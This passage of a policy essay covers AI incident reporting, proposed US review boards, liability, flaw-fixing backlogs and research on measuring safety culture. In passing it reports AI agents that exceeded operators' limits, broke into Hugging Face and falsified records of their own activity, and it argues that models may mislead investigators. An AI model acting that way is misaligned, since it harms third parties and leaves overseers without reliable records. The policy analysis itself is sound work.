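GovAI therefore wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and to specify which data developers must keep. Under the voluntary practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. The logs need particular care because METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified parts of the record of their own activity. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that training by trial and reward gives models an incentive to mislead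 investigators, a problem with no reliable scientific remedy. A model asked why it did something may give a plausible but false explanation, so records kept by a separate system that the model cannot edit are much better evidence.

### A review board

Several American lawmakers want a standing body to investigate AI incidents, as the NTSB does for aviation. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September. The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and digital forensic experts. It would examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight as well as successful attacks, but would not assign legal fault.

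The bill's scope may be too narrow for the cases that inspired it. The board would review attacks by AI agents on federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the board might be able to review its case only under a separate power to study weaknesses in the AI supply chain. The visa applications reached a federal website but were not an attack. The board would avoid this problem if it could choose to review any case in which an agent exceeded its operator's limits.

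In November, members of both parties proposed another bill to create a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and technology companies. Bipartisan support matters because a board has to survive a change of government. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order, without the power to subpoena anyone. In 2024, after hackers had read the email of senior American officials, the board found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The new administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

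Some opponents see no need for a new system. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans complain that federal agencies are failing to enforce existing laws. This objection is reasonable when an incident breaks a law, as breaking into a computer usually does. But existing hacking laws were written to punish people who intend to break in, and they fit badly when a company's software does so against the company's wishes. Prosecution also doesn't produce recommendations for other developers.

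A board would also have difficulty finding independent experts, a problem aviation has largely avoided. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or hope to do so. Unless a board can pay competitive salaries and limit its staff's ties to industry, it may have to rely on experts from the companies it investigates.

### Candour and liability

An honest incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would want exactly these facts. A cautious legal department will therefore remove so much to limit legal risk that the report becomes useless. The White House makes this worse by demanding both immediate disclosure and cooperation with law enforcement from companies.

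Aviation separates learning from accidents from assigning blame. Pilots send reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, and American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Markey's bill borrows part of this design by denying its board the power to assign fault. GovAI proposes to pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, in which a company that reports early and candidly receives some legal protection.

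Protection for frontier developers that report incidents is harder to justify than protection for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a career, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars risks a fine it can easily afford. People injured by an AI system may also need the company's account to prove their case. Anonymity is also less effective for developers. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing the name because there are so many pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so anyone in the field could guess which one wrote an unusual report.

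A narrow version of the idea, which would in effect extend just culture to companies, meets most of these objections. The law could keep the report itself out of court but leave the underlying logs, emails and witnesses available to anyone who sues. Companies would lose the protection if they reported late, left out something important or had acted recklessly.

Mandatory reporting reduces the disincentive to disclose incidents, even without immunity for those who report. Arnold and Llerena observe that under the present, mostly voluntary arrangement, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say little. If every developer had to report the same events, reporting would no longer single out the honest ones.

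### Open models, agents and reports from the public

Most of these rules apply to companies that train very large models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows why such a threshold misses some capable systems. A smaller model can make up for less training by working longer on each problem or sampling many answers, so a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ calculations to train might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold. Software that gives a modest model tools and memory can also turn it into a powerful agent without more training.

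Matias and Zhang make a similar case about New York's law, and propose judging risk by how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. They are particularly worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI can search its records for misbehaving agents, but the developer of an open model has no records of what people do with their copies. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on ordinary machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The models' developers might not see such an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone from the developer to the businesses that build and run agents.

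Reporting requirements would burden small deployers. A dental practice with an AI receptionist should not have to file the same forms as OpenAI. Matias and Zhang partly anticipate this problem by asking for infrastructure that makes reporting cheap and common standards for what a report contains. They also want strong rules on conflicts of interest. For a small deployer, a short form and a duty to report only serious harm would probably be enough. A criminal running an open model at home will not report anything, so victims and hosting services would have to report those incidents.

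Members of the public can already report critical safety incidents to California. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also let the public submit confidential reports, but it contains no protection for whistleblowers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The bill would therefore not protect an employee with the best evidence if the employer found out about the report. It would also override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. A single national rule would spare companies from filing three times, but the states would lose their rules even if the federal ones turned out weaker. California's law already takes a gentler approach. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the state may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the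 federal one is at least as strict, and may withdraw that permission if the federal standard weakens.

### Sharing

Disclosure can help other companies quickly. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach, other developers searched their own records and found similar incidents that months of separate monitoring had missed. This is the strongest evidence from 2026 that incident reports are worth having.

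Private sharing is harder to assess. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. How they put the agreement into practice is unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Developers can be franker in such an exchange than in a public report, but a hospital or small developer outside the group doesn't receive the information.

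Governments can also fail to pass on what they learn. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since federal agencies are better equipped to act on national security threats. EU law lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Publishing a report that explains exactly how agents broke into a system could help the next attacker, so the full version should go only to those who can fix the weakness, and everyone else should get a shorter version soon afterwards.

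### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

Most reporting laws require nothing more once the authorities have the report. The last reform GovAI proposes would require developers to plan a fix for each failure, have somebody check that they carried it out, and spread the lesson across the industry. Under the voluntary practices, developers should verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. Anthropic revised its evaluation process after the visa applications and the false police tip, but GovAI's follow-up matters because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the revision was adequate.

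Reports of software flaws can arrive faster than repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. A review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The gap is very large, though some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger did not yet show.

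This is partly because reports can arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. Suppose a small team of volunteers maintains a popular program and can fix ten flaws a month. If it receives 50 reports a month, 480 will be waiting after a year. If better AI doubles the reports to 100 a month and the team still fixes ten, 1,080 will be waiting. The extra reports make nobody safer unless they help the team pick the worst flaws to fix first. They may also do harm, because maintainers have to read them all and attackers can use similar AI to find the same flaws.

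Sending a tested repair with each report would help more. If that let the team work twice as fast, the team would fix 20 flaws a month. Money would also help. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would have CISA award grants to American developers of critical open-source software. Anthropic and other companies that profit from powerful models could reasonably pay for some of this work, since they are adding to the queue.

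A fix also protects nobody until people install it. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned the White House in November that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. A hospital cannot switch off its records system on a busy afternoon to update it, so its managers need enough technical staff, a tested backup and a regular time for updates long before a flaw is reported.

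## Does safety culture make things safer, and can it be measured for AI?

Researchers have spent decades trying to measure safety culture and find out whether it prevents accidents, mostly in factories, hospitals and transport. Good practices alone don't prove a good safety culture, since a hospital that installs software updates promptly may just have a good schedule. Workplaces where staff think managers take safety seriously tend to have fewer injuries afterwards. But the link is modest, and part of it may run the other way, because injuries also change what staff think. There is even less evidence for AI. The best-known figures count incidents in the news, which can rise even while AI becomes safer.

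### Questionnaires, interviews and behaviour

Most organisations that measure safety culture start with a staff questionnaire. EUROCONTROL developed one with two British universities, and air traffic organisations across Europe began using it in 2005. By 2024, 33 countries had used it, most of them more than once. Its 48 questions cover eight dimensions: management's commitment to safety, colleagues' commitment, collaboration and involvement, just culture and reporting, communication and learning, risk handling, staff and equipment, and procedures and training.

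Strictly speaking, such a questionnaire measures safety climate, which is how staff currently see their organisation's safety policies and practices. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* compares climate to a person's mood and culture to personality. The answers can also be hard to interpret. Someone who ticks "neutral" may be unsure, think the question does not apply, or prefer not to say, even in an anonymous survey. EUROCONTROL's investigators therefore follow up worrying answers in confidential workshops, which often produce the most useful recommendations. They have also surveyed five companies at one airport and put the results on a single chart so each could see where another did better. A developer, a software supplier and a clinic that all handle the same AI note-taker could try the same.

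How specific the questions are also matters. A general questionnaire might ask whether management gives safety a high priority, while one for lorry drivers might ask whether the company cares more about punctual delivery than about the driver. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, pooled 120 samples covering 81,213 people and found that industry-specific questions predicted safe behaviour better than general ones, but predicted accidents and injuries no better. A survey of clinics might therefore need both kinds, including a question on whether doctors have time to check each AI-written note.

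Interviews and observation can reveal things a questionnaire misses. In *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), a study of English intensive care units, a junior doctor described inserting tubes into patients' veins with no protection but gloves. One senior doctor did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. These methods take a lot of time, though. The researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 units.

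Investigators can also look at behaviour, such as how often staff report mistakes, but a high reporting rate may mean that the workplace is dangerous or that staff are open about mistakes. An American audit found that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. Suppose two factories each have 30 injuries a year. If staff at the first trust their managers and report 27, while staff at the second are afraid and report 10, the second will appear almost three times as safe.

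### Survey scores and later injuries

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined studies that compared safety climate survey scores with injuries. They separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it. A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 would mean that injuries fell in a straight line as scores rose.

| What the studies compared | Average correlation | Number of results |
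|---|---|---|
| A group's climate score and its later injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| A group's earlier injuries and its climate score | −0.29 | 10 |
| Earlier injuries and an individual worker's score | −0.16 | 32 |
| Managers' commitment, as the group saw it, and later injuries | −0.30 | 10 |

A correlation of −0.24 is useful but far from decisive. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58% of the workplaces in the worse half for safety climate would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 42% of those in the better half. The link varied widely between settings, from strong to absent or slightly reversed. It also weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to present danger.

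The first two rows of the table suggest that injuries predict climate at least as well as climate predicts injuries. That makes sense, since a worker who has just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of the company's safety policies. But the difference between −0.24 and −0.29 is small enough to be chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individual and group scores, found the opposite order (−0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for earlier ones). *Leading and lagging* (Payne, 2010) matched survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites to company records. Opinions of routine housekeeping were linked to environmental incidents both in the year before the survey and in the year after.

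Dangerous work can also create a misleading correlation. Many questionnaires ask how risky the job is. A firefighter will report more risk than a librarian and suffer more injuries, however good the fire station's culture. Beus and colleagues found that such questions made the link with earlier injuries look stronger than it was. Surveys can also undercount injuries. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building workers in Ethiopia, notes that people forget injuries or hide them from their employer, and that surveys miss workers whose injuries forced them to leave.

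Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of accident prevention, with searches up to July 2015. Attempts to improve safety climate, for example by training managers to talk about safety, had modest, short-term effects. Limited evidence suggested that more intensive group discussions had a strong and longer-lasting effect. Engineering changes worked best, especially when workers did not have to decide to use them, and training did little on its own. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, but the ranking fits what happened on Swedish roads, where barriers saved drivers who kept making mistakes.

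These results support working on safety culture as one measure among several. They also suggest looking at how staff view managers' commitment to safety, which was the most dependable predictor of injuries that Beus and colleagues found.

Frontier AI developers would be much harder to study this way. A researcher would need about 130 workplaces to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. None of them has had a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether a survey score predicts one. There are enough hospitals and other deployers for such a study, and their everyday errors are common enough to count.

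### Infections in Michigan and England

The best-known attempt to combine technical rules with a change of culture aimed to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs or monitor a patient. In the mid-2000s, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, choosing a safer vein, and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The programme also set up safety teams and held regular meetings to change how staff worked together. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use.

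The Michigan study had no comparison group, but later research suggests the effect was probably real. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. More than 200 units joined in four successive groups. The first adult units started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 days, and by the end the rate across all adult units was 1.48, almost exactly what Michigan had achieved. Those two figures alone would suggest that the programme was a great success.

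But the units joined the programme in stages, and each new group started at roughly the infection rate that the previous group had reached after joining. Infections had therefore been falling just as fast in units that were still waiting. The fall did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace. Little of the improvement in English hospitals can therefore be credited to the programme.

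Even this conclusion is uncertain, for two reasons. The programme's methods were on a public website from the start, so some units waiting to join may have begun using them early, and the programme may have caused part of the general trend. Units also differed in how often they tested for infections. Among 17 units whose records reviewers checked, the number of blood tests for bacteria ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days, and units that test less will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also notes how much detection and reporting varied. England later set up a standard national system for counting these infections.

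Dixon-Woods and colleagues had watched 17 of the participating units. In 11, staff thought the programme had changed little. The government had promoted the same practices since 2007, and many doctors saw the programme as one more order from above. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Five units used the programme to strengthen work they had already begun. Only one was transformed. Its staff were shocked by how high their infection rate was, and a young senior doctor insisted on the same rules for everyone. Nurses observed senior and junior doctors alike and spoke up when they saw a mistake.

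Most units had therefore reached good practice without the programme's cultural side, and in other studies disinfectant and full sterile drapes achieved similar reductions on their own. Culture seems to have mattered most where knowledge was not enough because junior staff needed permission to correct their seniors. The English result suggests that if an AI company starts a safety culture programme and has fewer incidents a year later, the programme may not be the cause. To check, the company could introduce the programme to different teams in different months and compare their incidents with those of the teams still waiting.

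### Culture as something to install

Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, thinks the trouble with safety culture starts with how managers and engineers use the term. She describes three ideas of it. Some writers treat it as a set of attitudes that causes safe behaviour, and others as a feature of an organisation that managers can engineer. Silbey favours a third idea, common among sociologists, that culture emerges from how people live and work together, including their conflicts, so nobody can simply impose a better one.

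In her view, the first two ideas obscure the role of power. They tend to focus on the attitudes of workers at the bottom of an organisation, who have the least authority over budgets, staffing and deadlines. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations there.

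Silbey also argues that the timing of the phrase's rise is suspicious. She found no use of it before 1980, about 570 uses in the 1990s and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. By her account, politicians over the same period were weakening the regulators, unions and lawsuits that had made companies pay for accidents. She does not claim that one trend caused the other. The phrase also spread for a more obvious reason, which is that nuclear experts found a use for it after Chernobyl.

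Kroll and colleagues apply the argument to AI, warning that a company cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. A culture may allow a junior engineer to object to a launch, but the objection changes nothing unless the company has decided in advance to accept a loss when someone objects. Otherwise the engineer has to win the same argument every time, usually against more powerful people who have a deadline to meet.

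Their example of a decision made in advance is the "error budget", an agreed amount of failure that some teams running large websites use. If a service promises to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually overrule this, but companies customarily make that difficult and require a written review. The clinic could adopt a similar rule and turn its AI note-taker off for prescriptions whenever a weekly check finds more than two wrong doses in 1,000 notes. A doctor who found a third wrong dose would then not have to persuade partners who are concerned about how many patients the clinic sees.

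Error budgets work partly because a company loses customers when its website fails. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, the commitment has to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

Measurement is still useful despite Silbey's criticism, which fits the finding that managers' commitment predicts injuries best. The criticism also gives investigators better questions to ask: who can stop a launch, how often anyone has done so, and what happened to that person's career.

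### Will safety culture take hold in AI?

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, wants AI to have a safety culture, but he argued in 2023 that the industry lacks much of what sustains one in other fields. Events in 2026 support some of his reasons more than others.

Manheim's first reason is that people stay alert to risks that they meet every day or that could hurt them personally, as a pilot's mistake can, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. His claim that they are rare no longer holds up well. From late August 2026, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, so engineers at frontier companies now have regular reminders. But the harm still fell mostly on others, including Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and an Australian government agency. The companies did face investigations and lawsuits, which gives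 managers a reason to care, but programmers learn much less from a legal bill two years later than pilots learn from a near miss.

Manheim also pointed out that safety cultures grow around routines. A surgical team can repeat a checklist at every operation because the dangers are familiar, while many feared AI dangers have not yet appeared in a form that a checklist could cover. This is now only partly true, because engineers can monitor every training run, protect the logs and check containment until these steps become habits. But these steps address kinds of misbehavior that people have already seen. There is still no dependable routine for checking whether a model behaves well only because it has learned to pass tests.

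The third reason is that AI inherited many of its norms from universities, where few researchers had to consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prized speed. Cultures are hard to change once established, and Manheim doubted that companies were hiring enough people who would try. In 2026, many AI employees and several chief executives called for ways to pace AI development. Those calls express attitudes, but Silbey's argument is a reason to look at practice. OpenAI, for example, began monitoring its reinforcement learning runs only after outside researchers had started testing its system.

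That episode supports Manheim's hopeful suggestion that audits can make a lack of safety common knowledge, though he thinks they help most where people already care about safety. Managers find it harder to leave a gap unfixed once everyone knows about it.

### Why did the count of AI incidents rise?

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. It is tempting to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous. But the count depends on three things multiplied together:

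reported incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the database

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people used AI a billion times in 2024, that 2.33 of every million uses led to an incident, and that one incident in ten reached the database. That gives 233. Several different changes could then produce the 2025 figure:

| What changed | Uses (millions) | Incidents per million uses | Share reported | Count |
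|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2024 | 1,000 | 2.33 | 10% | 233 |
| Only more use | 1,554 | 2.33 | 10% | 362 |
| Only more reporting | 1,000 | 2.33 | 15.54% | 362 |
| Only more danger | 1,000 | 3.62 | 10% | 362 |
| More use and reporting, less danger | 2,000 | 1.207 | 15% | 362 |

In the last row, each use of AI is about half as dangerous as before, yet the count rises just as much. Total harm still matters to a society, and because use doubles, the true number of incidents in that row is slightly higher than in 2024 (about 2,410 against 2,330).

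The choice of what to count matters even more. The World Internet Conference reported more than 7,900 incidents for 2024, over 30 times the AI Index's figure. A simple count also gives a chatbot's embarrassing answer the same weight as an event in which people died.

Companies could supply the number of uses, but the share of incidents that reach a database is harder to find. Researchers could estimate it by comparing two lists compiled in different ways. Suppose a news-based database has 233 incidents and a survey of hospitals, banks and schools finds 100, of which 20 are also in the database. The database then contains 20% of the incidents the survey found, which suggests a true total of about 1,165 (233 ÷ 0.2). If the share rose to 31% the next year, better reporting alone would explain a rise like the AI Index's. The estimated total would be too low if both lists overrepresented the same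 dramatic cases, so the survey should not rely on the news.

### Indicators for a society

A country cannot hand out one questionnaire and read off its safety culture, because, as with road safety, each group has its own. Surveys of what people say they do, such as the Melbourne and KPMG study, can reveal careless habits but not how much harm follows. A small set of indicators based mainly on behaviour would be more useful:

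| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million uses, by type of use | Whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use | Companies hold the figures and can define a "use" to suit themselves |
| Near misses that organisations report for each serious incident | Whether people report before harm occurs | Organisations can pad the number with trivial reports |
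| Days from an incident to its discovery, and from discovery to warning those affected | Whether developers and deployers are looking for trouble | It leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered |
| Share of reported faults that someone independent has confirmed as fixed | Whether organisations learn | Companies may fix the easy faults first |
| Share of planted errors that users catch at work | Whether people really check AI output | People may be more careful if they suspect a test |
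| Launches that staff delayed over safety, with an anonymous survey on whether objecting is safe | Whether concerns affect decisions | Companies can stage token delays, and frightened staff may not answer honestly |

The third indicator would have shown a clear problem in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each took roughly two months to notice that one of their models had caused an incident. But a company's average can also get worse when its habits improve, because a company that finally searches its old records will find incidents from a year ago. Whoever publishes the figures should therefore list newly found old cases separately.

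No single indicator is safe to reward or penalise on its own. If a regulator gave bonuses for near-miss reports, companies would soon file thousands of worthless ones, and if it fined companies for near misses, they would stop reporting them. The indicators are harder to manipulate when read together. For example, a rise in near-miss reports is a good sign if serious incidents per use are steady or falling and organisations are fixing faults faster, while a fall is a bad sign if users are also catching fewer planted errors.

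Planted errors are probably the best measure to start with, because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. A health regulator could plant 200 AI-written notes with a wrong dose among the ordinary work of many clinics, and have the software withdraw each one before it could reach a pharmacy. If doctors caught 120 of 200 one year and 150 of 200 the next, the improvement would be unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator should also count the correct notes that doctors sent back, because doctors who became more suspicious of every note would catch more planted errors too.
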